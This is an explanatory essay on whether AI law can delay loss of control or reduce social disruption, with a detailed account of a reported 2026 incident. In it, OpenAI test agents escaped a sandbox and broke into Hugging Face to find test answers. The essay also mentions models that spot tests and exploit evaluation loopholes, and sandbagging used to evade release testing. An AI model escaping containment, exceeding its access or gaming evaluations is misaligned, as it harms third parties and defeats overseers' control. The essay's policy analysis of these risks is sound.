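# Whether AI regulation can delay loss of control and reduce social disruption

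## Loss of control, social disruption and how a law takes effect

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Can a law that takes this long still change how the arrival of advanced AI goes?

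Whether AI regulation can work depends on its aim. Some people want it to delay the point at which humans lose control of advanced AI. Others want it to reduce the disruption when AI changes work, crime and public services faster than a society can adjust. A law might do well at one and fail completely at the other.

### Loss of control, sudden and gradual

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems whose actions have major consequences. A chatbot that gives wrong answers is still under control, because its maker can retrain it or switch it off.

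Official definitions vary around this core. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

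The choice of definition matters to legislators. Stix and colleagues also quote a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which loss of control requires only that an AI system operate beyond the scope its operators intended. Loss of control has already happened under that definition, but not under the one Bengio and colleagues use.

Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system robustly pursues the goals its developers intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control. This leaves some room for law, because a statute can require monitoring, restricted access and a working off switch even if nobody knows how to align a system.

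People can lose control of AI in two ways. One is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems act to evade or resist human oversight. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the chance.

In a gradual handover, people lose control without any AI system rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and voters. Once AI does the work more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants while people as a whole lose influence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues,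 2026) describes the same process inside organisations, where people give control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody has the standing to refuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalls or people push back, the handover might not be completed.

A sudden takeover might begin inside one company and unfold within days, so a law would have to be working before it began. A gradual handover leaves legislators years to act, but there is no single event that marks when they should.

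### Social disruption

Social disruption is harm from change that comes faster than people and institutions can adapt to, such as sudden job loss, waves of cyberattacks or failing public services. It can happen even when every AI system remains under its owner's control. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with software in a single quarter and its competitors follow. The companies could switch the software off, but thousands of people would still be out of work before any retraining courses opened.

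AI systems that remain under human control can still do harm when criminals or spies direct them. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of November 2025 in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, executed most of the operations under human direction and oversight. A fault in one model can also spread to many services at once because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

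Speed makes both loss of control and social disruption worse. In *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, AI Impacts compares the situation to driving, where perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. It also lists the counterargument that AI helps people detect dangers and respond to them faster. Which effect is larger probably varies by field. A software company can release a fix in hours, while a health service needs years to train a nurse.

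### Frontier models and how they improve

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change over time, so a law that defines them by a fixed measure may soon cover the wrong ones.

The usual measure is compute, the computing power used to train, study or run AI models, often counted in operations (single arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic blog on constitutional law, only a limited number of frontier developers can realistically judge with confidence whether a model crosses that threshold.

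Inference means running a trained model. Developers can improve a model's results by using more compute at this stage, which lets it work through more steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make legal thresholds less effective if they count only training compute.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each better model speeds up the work on the next, so the time between generations shrinks. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process is starting across the industry and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. The process can go on inside a company, with no product launch to alert a regulator.

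### From a proposal to a change in conduct

A proposed law is drafted and passed, comes into force, is explained in guidance, is enforced, and finally changes what companies do. Delays can occur at every stage.

Drafting a law is slow partly because AI companies hold most of the relevant information and publish little of it. Officials who act before they have firm evidence risk writing useless rules, but waiting for it leaves the public exposed. Negotiating and amending the bill takes more time, and some bills fail. When a bill passes, legislatures commonly set a start date well after the vote so that companies can prepare, and they can postpone that date.

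Guidance and enforcement get less public attention, yet they can delay a law that has already passed. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the clearest case. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, traces delays in applying the Act to the late naming of national authorities and the late publication of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. In *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Euronews (2025) quoted the head of an association of compliance assessors, who said that many member states had missed their deadline for naming authorities and that the system could not fully function without them. Some states had still named none when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A later start date does not by itself produce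 the missing standards, and Verfassungsblog argues that a company that cannot comply today because it lacks a standard may still be waiting for it when the new date comes.

Even an enforced law may not change what companies do if their conduct falls outside its terms. But a company that expects a new duty may change its practices before the law takes effect, because rebuilding its systems takes time. The date in the statute is therefore only a rough guide to when companies change their conduct.

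AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task these agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continues and a law takes three years to get from first draft to changed conduct, the length will double a little over five times in that period. Agents would then be able to handle tasks about 35 times as long as those the law's drafters had studied. The multiple would be higher if Amodei is right about the pace since the summer.

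How much a law's lateness matters depends on its aim. A law meant to prevent sudden loss of control is useless unless it changes conduct before the loss happens. Measures against social disruption can still help when they are late. For example, a retraining fund that opens a year late fails the people who lost their jobs that year, but it can help those who lose them the next. Gradual loss of control falls between these cases, because delegating too many decisions to AI would eventually make a law too late, but nobody can say in advance which delegation will do so.

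### Development, release and adoption

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing development inside a company, public release, or adoption across the economy. People who argue about AI laws often have different meanings in mind.

Development covers training, testing and a company's own use of its new models. The main reason to slow it is to delay loss of control, since a dangerous system can exist, and recursive self-improvement can proceed, without any customer seeing the result. Slowing development would also postpone some social disruption, because products can't displace people before they are built, but it would delay useful products too.

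A rule that bars a company from releasing a model until outsiders have tested it mainly reduces disruption, because it gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software before criminals get a better tool for attacking it. The rule does less against loss of control. It keeps a risky model out of many hands, but the company can go on using the model itself. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers already have internal systems more capable than their public ones. A long wait for release could widen that gap.

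Adoption is the spread of AI through businesses, schools and government offices, and it can lag far behind release. Bengio and colleagues reported that, early in 2026, more than half the population of some countries used AI, while the share across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America was probably below a tenth. Slowing adoption helps reduce disruption by giving workers and public services time to adjust. It could also delay gradual loss of control, which happens through adoption. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. Their aim is accountability, not slower adoption, but such a rule would limit how quickly an organisation could hand its decisions over to AI, though it would not address a takeover that began in a laboratory.

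### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, names Modal Labs as a second company that the models hacked.

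Covino and colleagues date the escape to about 9 July and the start of the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. The first accounts understated the scale of the attack. A review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers had already seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

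Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and people regained control when Hugging Face ended the attack and OpenAI deactivated the prototype. The incident was therefore not a loss of control in the strict sense. But for more than a week, the company responsible did not know what its own systems were doing, so it could not stop them.

The incident happened during development, so a rule about public release would not have applied. Covino and colleagues found no US federal requirement to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. They judged that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the state laws in California, Illinois and New York. The public's knowledge of the incident depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

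*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* is a statement by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert body set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all been present in a real system. It said that stopping the agents involved gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no numerical estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

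Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected a tried remedy, corporate liability. The two sides are closer on the facts than that title suggests, because the panel itself says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. They disagree about what the law should do next. If carelessness explains most of what happened, courts and regulators can address much of it with their existing powers. If training methods produce agents that break rules and hide it, more secure test environments will help only while the agents cannot defeat them.

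Carelessness at OpenAI alone is a poor explanation. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found four cases, by Rosenbacke and colleagues' count, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Lax oversight across the industry would explain that finding as well as a flaw in training would.

The incident quickly had a political effect. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of frontier models, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had forced his company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden", Axios reported in an article on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international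 pacing framework signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies.

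## The view that law comes too late

On the most pessimistic view, regulation can neither delay loss of control nor reduce social disruption, because the AI systems lawmakers had in mind are obsolete by the time a law changes what companies do. The worry is much older than AI. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found that legal scholars writing about railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet had described law as losing a race with technology.

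### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the worry its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a government could easily change a technology's course while it is young, but nobody then knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

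Both halves of the dilemma come from widespread use. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many harms become visible only once people use a technology widely and build their work around it. By then, the technology is hard to change. A hospital can quickly drop an AI scheduling system it has tried on one ward, but not after it has dismissed its schedulers and rewritten its contracts around the system.

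"Costly and slow" is about right for social disruption. Strict loss of control, which is permanent, is a harder case than any Collingridge described, because the event that would prove the need for a law would also leave no one able to apply it.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. These remedies all aim to keep decisions reversible. People who cite the dilemma to show that law is futile tend to omit them. However, the remedies assume that somebody accountable to the public chooses between technologies, and a few companies make most of those choices about frontier AI.

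### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would trouble even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon, since it would not know what to put in it. The pacing problem would trouble even a parliament that knew exactly what to do. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe it as the "structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change". (The similar phrase "pacing the frontier" means something else, a deliberate limit on how fast AI models improve.)

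Legislatures can take up only a few issues in a session, and often need a crisis before they take up a new one. Agencies must gather enough evidence for their rules to survive in court. Courts follow precedent, and a single case can last years. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's business practices in 2001, some of the conduct was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry.

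Laws can also stay in force after the science behind them has changed. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at a time when scientists thought such substances were rare. Later research suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that the law's wording did not allow it, and Congress did not amend the law until 1996.

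Bennett Moses thinks it is misleading to picture law and technology as racing along one track. She instead identifies four problems: a new technology may need a law of its own, judges may be unsure whether an existing rule applies to it, the rule may cover harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct, or the reason for the rule may have disappeared. Only some of these are problems of speed. For AI, it helps to separate acting too late from aiming at the wrong thing and from not knowing what is going on.

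### Lateness, poor aim and missing information

A law is merely late when its terms are right but it takes effect after the harm. If the US Congress now required AI companies to report incidents involving their internal models, the requirement would come too late for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but it could still help with the next attack. Faster drafting or an earlier start date fixes this kind of failure.

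Drafting a law faster does not help if the law targets the wrong thing. Bennett Moses imagines a rule against driving vehicles through a park, which would ban a silent "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off people but might allow a noisy "hover car" that flies over the grass. She also cites the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protected workers with an existing impairment. When she wrote in 2007, it probably did not protect a healthy worker whose employer feared a future illness after seeing a genetic test.

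Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators who act early get the details wrong, and that the mistakes last because businesses reorganise around a statute and some of them come to benefit from keeping it. They cite a California rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. They also expect laws that single out models by training compute to cover many more models than their sponsors intended. They advise letting courts apply general principles and, if legislatures act at all, giving statutes expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

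Their warning is fair, but it offers no way around Collingridge's dilemma. Whether a late rule or a badly aimed one is worse depends on the harm. Lateness is worse when the harm is a permanent loss of control, because a badly aimed disclosure rule only wastes money until somebody repeals it.

The remaining failure is that officials don't know what they are regulating. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, compares AI to the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash, which few members of parliament, regulators or even bank directors understood because the expertise was inside the firms. He asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 MPs might have the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one. This anecdote is more a joke than evidence, and a parliament can hire advisers. But Dickinson and Frazier make a related point about agencies, that a law requiring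 audits produces only the appearance of oversight if nobody funds the staff to evaluate them.

Money and legal access would fix only some of this, because the tests themselves have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. An official who relied on OpenAI's reports also could not have learned of the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI did.

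### Evidence that AI progress has sped up

If AI improved at a constant rate, legislators could at least learn to anticipate its progress. Acceleration would make that difficult, because a law based on last year's pace would be further behind than legislators had planned for.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to the past data for each measure, such as a straight line and a curve that bends sharply upwards, and compared how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

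Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. The rise between those dates was linear, so on this index the pace of progress more than doubled once and then held steady. But a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of real-world ability, so a steady climb could still mean rapidly growing effects on work or security.

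In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers to track the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR. This length has also grown faster since 2024. Todd reports a common argument that the growth should speed up, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over a task of several weeks needs few new skills for a task of several months.

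The most dramatic figures concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss and proposed it as a shared measure for AI companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham for METR, analysed the record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

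That might be a lasting change or a company catching up. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues for the second explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), saying that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line will flatten when the backlog runs out. Data from one company are not enough to show which explanation is right.

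Loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The broader indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

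The speed-up since 2024 is therefore well supported, and a second one in 2026 is clear in OpenAI's pretraining but not yet more broadly. The dispute over its cause matters less to legislators than to forecasters, because two years of delayed research arriving within six months are as hard to legislate for as a permanent change of pace. The argument that law comes too late does not depend on acceleration. Legislatures were already much slower than AI developers, and that would be enough if speed were all that mattered.

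### What European experts expected

Many specialists in AI policy expect governments to fall behind. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European experts in 2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a method that questions a panel over several rounds to bring out disagreements. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Nobody thought this unlikely, and 86% thought it undesirable.

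The 81% represents only 18 people. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Eight of the 22 were academics, seven worked for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, five were EU policymakers and two came from industry. People who already worried about regulation may have been more willing to reply. The researchers did not ask the question again in the second round, so the panel could not reconsider it in light of other members' arguments, as it could have in a conventional Delphi study.

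The figure is good evidence that pessimism was common among people close to EU policy, but it does little to show that the pessimism was justified. The panel's other answers are more useful. In the second round, 18 people rated what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as technology changed. They put money and staff for enforcement first, ahead of the power to update the rules and well ahead of a technology-neutral definition of AI. If the panel is right, an AI law is more likely to fail because too few people enforce it than because technology has outpaced its wording.

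### Why speed alone does not settle the matter

The argument from speed has a gap in it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the mismatch as

τ<sub>capability</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

where τ<sub>capability</sub> is the usual time between significant changes to AI systems in use, and τ<sub>response</sub> is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. Their subject is safeguards in general, but the condition fits statutes well. For frontier AI and national legislatures it almost certainly holds.

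It does not follow that control is slipping. Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between capability and control as

G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>

the difference between what AI systems can do that matters and what safeguards can handle. (They stress that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula organises the question and cannot yield a number.) Changes can arrive faster than responses without widening G, for two reasons. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and people may be able to postpone using a system until a response is ready. Even a widening gap may stay within a safe margin for a while. The reasoning also runs the other way, since a gap that stays the same size may have been dangerous from the start.

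Suppose that AI systems change significantly every six months and a legislature needs two years to respond. Four changes will occur before its first response. If the laws on fraud, product safety and data protection already cover three of them, the legislature only has to address the fourth. If a standing rule also forbids companies to deploy the fourth until they can show that it is safe, the legislature's slowness does no harm there either, though the public may have to go without a useful product.

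In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses observes that most new technology creates no need for law to catch up, because all conduct is already subject to law. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. She cites Oliver Wendell Holmes's mockery of a Vermont justice of the peace who refused to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Dickinson and Frazier extend this reasoning to AI, arguing that a company whose chatbot publishes damaging falsehoods about someone can face a defamation claim. After an accident with an autonomous machine, they argue, courts can ask whether the design was defective or an operator careless, as they have long done with other machines.

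This reply works best when a person or company uses AI to do something the law already forbids. It is weaker when an AI system does harm that nobody intended. Computer-crime laws often depend on whether a person meant to enter a system without permission. OpenAI was running a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. A negligence claim may still be possible, but the case clearly shows the problem Bennett Moses describes, in which a rule misses harmful conduct.

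General law is poorly suited to preventing loss of control because lawsuits and prosecutions mostly follow harm. They deter companies that expect to be around to pay, and they compensate people who survive to claim. Neither function would help much against a permanent loss of control. Damages caps, bankrupt defendants and court delays already limit what ordinary lawsuits can achieve, but after a permanent loss of control there might be no court whose orders anyone could carry out.

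A release can be postponed only if somebody has both the information and the authority to postpone it. A company can delay a release voluntarily, but it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Whether law comes too late therefore depends on what law is already in force when a new capability appears, rather than how fast legislatures work. For most disruption, a good deal of law is already in force. For sudden loss of control, any measure that legislators start to draft only after the danger has become obvious will come too late, as the pessimists argue.

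### Effects before enforcement

A member of the Delphi panel also objected to the idea that regulation must lag behind innovation, calling it "not universally true". This expert wrote that people misunderstand the purpose of regulation, which is to set out "societal values and expectations that new technologies need to align to". On this view a law does not have to anticipate each new model, because companies learn from it what the public will accept and design their products accordingly.

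Dickinson and Frazier, who would prefer fewer AI statutes, acknowledge that a new statute, once enacted, "sets expectations, reorients business models, and spawns compliance regimes". They see this as the danger, because a bad rule reshapes an industry as thoroughly as a good one. But if they are right about this influence, a law that takes effect late can still matter, because companies prepare for it in advance.

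The strength of the effect depends on whether companies believe the law will take effect and be enforced. The EU weakened that belief when it postponed parts of the AI Act, and a company that had prepared early may have concluded that waiting would have been cheaper. Competition weakens it further. If executives think that whoever builds the most capable system in the next 18 months will dominate the industry, a penalty that begins in 24 months will have little influence on their decisions.

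## The view that law can buy time before control is lost

Competition may tempt a company to ignore a penalty that is two years away, but it is also the main reason why some people inside AI companies want a law. They do not expect legislators to keep up with AI. They want legislators to slow it down, so that safety researchers have longer to work before anyone builds a system that people cannot control. The argument has four premises:

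1. The more capable AI systems are, the more harm they can do if people lose control of them.
2. Making capable systems safe takes time.
3. Competition stops any one company from slowing down much on its own.
4. A law binds all the companies in a country at once.

If these are true, a law can give safety researchers time that no single company could afford to give them.

Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that danger rises with capability. He thinks more capable agents with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe. That follows if safeguards stay as they are, but the danger need not rise if safeguards improve as fast as the systems do. His argument therefore depends on the claim that safety work needs more time than it is getting.

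The premise about competition describes a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies' position. Two companies may both prefer that both slow down. But a company can win the market by racing if its rival slows, and loses the market by slowing if its rival races, so each races whatever it expects the other to do.

A law can change this calculation. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly racing while its rivals obeyed the law, inspectors would catch it with probability p, and the penalty would be F. Racing stops paying when

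pF > G

If the winner might dominate an industry, G is so large that no ordinary fine will exceed it. A law to slow AI therefore needs penalties that threaten a company's existence, or inspectors who catch a breach early enough to stop it.

Anthropic argued against slowing down alone in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement that the Council on Foreign Relations dates to 4 June 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, a company that paused by itself would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with verification. This conclusion suits a company that wants to keep developing AI, but outside experts gave a similar explanation in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and added that companies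 want neutral, government-backed checks that a slowdown is happening.

Companies can't easily arrange such a slowdown among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A national law would solve that problem at home, though it would not bind Chinese developers.

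### From Grace's essay to the employees' letter

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made an early and influential case for buying time in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who feared human extinction from AI had barely considered slowing it down. They had spent years on the hugely ambitious task of designing a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), yet dismissed coordination between developers as too ambitious.

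Many of them assumed that a valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Grace answered with examples of ones that people have held back out of caution, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetically modified food. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though, as far as Grace knew, they had never explicitly agreed to avoid it.

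These examples show that restraint is common, though the vaccine ban may have led to many deaths. Restraint was also easier in these cases than it is with AI. A cloned child or a nuclear power station is hard to hide, whereas a company can improve an AI model without any outsider noticing. A lead in AI may also speed up a company's work on the next model more than a lead in vaccines sped up work on the next vaccine.

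Grace's first guess was that some effort to slow AI was probably worthwhile, but she did not endorse any particular restriction. She wanted people to examine the options before rejecting them, and she criticised treating a rule as worthless unless it would stop every dangerous project. The case for delay depends on avoiding that standard, since a one-year delay can be valuable even if nobody can make it permanent.

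By July 2026 the idea had reached staff at the leading AI companies. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun human understanding and control, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

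The open letter had 1,224 signatures at publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and 1,324 at a later count (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind.

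The signatories had different views on slowing down. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who know the industry well think competition prevents companies from slowing down. It is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because people could sign it for very different reasons.

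### What the extra time would be for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had opposed earlier calls for a pause, including a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He objected that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive people or hack computers. Studying alignment on them, he writes, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

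He now thinks researchers would have plenty to do. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe, reproduce and try to correct. He believes that if a slowdown gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent the time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

In 2022, Grace listed a version of this reasoning among the objections to slowing AI. Some people told her that safety work is most productive just before dangerous systems arrive, so the best plan is to get close to them and then stop. This is an objection only to slowing down too early, so anyone who accepted it in 2022 and now thinks those systems are close has a reason to want a slowdown today.

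Alignment researchers may have had little to study in 2023, but Amodei's account omits that governments could have used the time to hire inspectors, draft powers and develop ways to check what companies do with their chips, none of which requires a dangerous model. According to the July letter, the world still lacks such tools, and a slowdown in 2023 would at least have given governments longer to build them. Amodei would probably reply that rules written so early would have addressed the wrong risks, and Anthropic's experience gives him some evidence. He says that when the company commits itself to a fixed list of safety requirements, those that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while major risks turn out not to be on the list.

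In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants development to continue at a speed that safety work can match. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that the popularity of this idea hides the lack of agreement on what it would mean in practice. A law would have to specify what companies must do or stop doing, and inspectors would have to be able to check it.

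### Testing with the power to block a release

Amodei had already proposed one such rule in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should treat frontier models as the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, which may not carry passengers until they pass technical tests. Anthropic had supported laws that only require companies to disclose their safety practices, including laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says this was the right approach while the risks were vague, but that the risks are no longer vague.

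Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute must submit it to a qualified outside tester. The tester measures the risk in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results are bad enough, the government can block the release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

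Such a rule slows development indirectly. A company that can't sell its new model loses revenue that would help pay for the next one, so it has a reason to finish its safeguards early. But the June proposal gives the government power only over deployment, so it would do little to slow recursive self-improvement unless legislators extended it to internal use, as Amodei proposed in November.

A tester needs access to the model, ideally both with and without its safeguards, and tests that the model does not recognise as tests. A company could evade the rule by keeping its training just below the compute threshold and making up the difference with inference, by hiring a lenient tester, or by training the model to do badly on dangerous tasks. Anthropic's detailed version of the proposal addresses some of this. According to The Decoder, it calls for a review of the criteria at least once a year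 and an eventual switch from compute to measured capability. It also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

Nolan reports that in mid-2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that it also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Officials did this with few published rules. These cases show that a government can hold back a model quickly, and why Amodei wants limits on that power.

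### Embedded evaluators

Testing a finished model reveals little about how the company made it or uses it in private. Amodei's September essay therefore begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have much the same access to a company's systems as its employees. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside large banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models.

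Amodei's reason is that a company's own reports, however long, are selective. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In July, an evaluator inside OpenAI with access to its network records might have noticed the agents' escape before the company did, although OpenAI's own engineers had the same access and missed it for more than a week.

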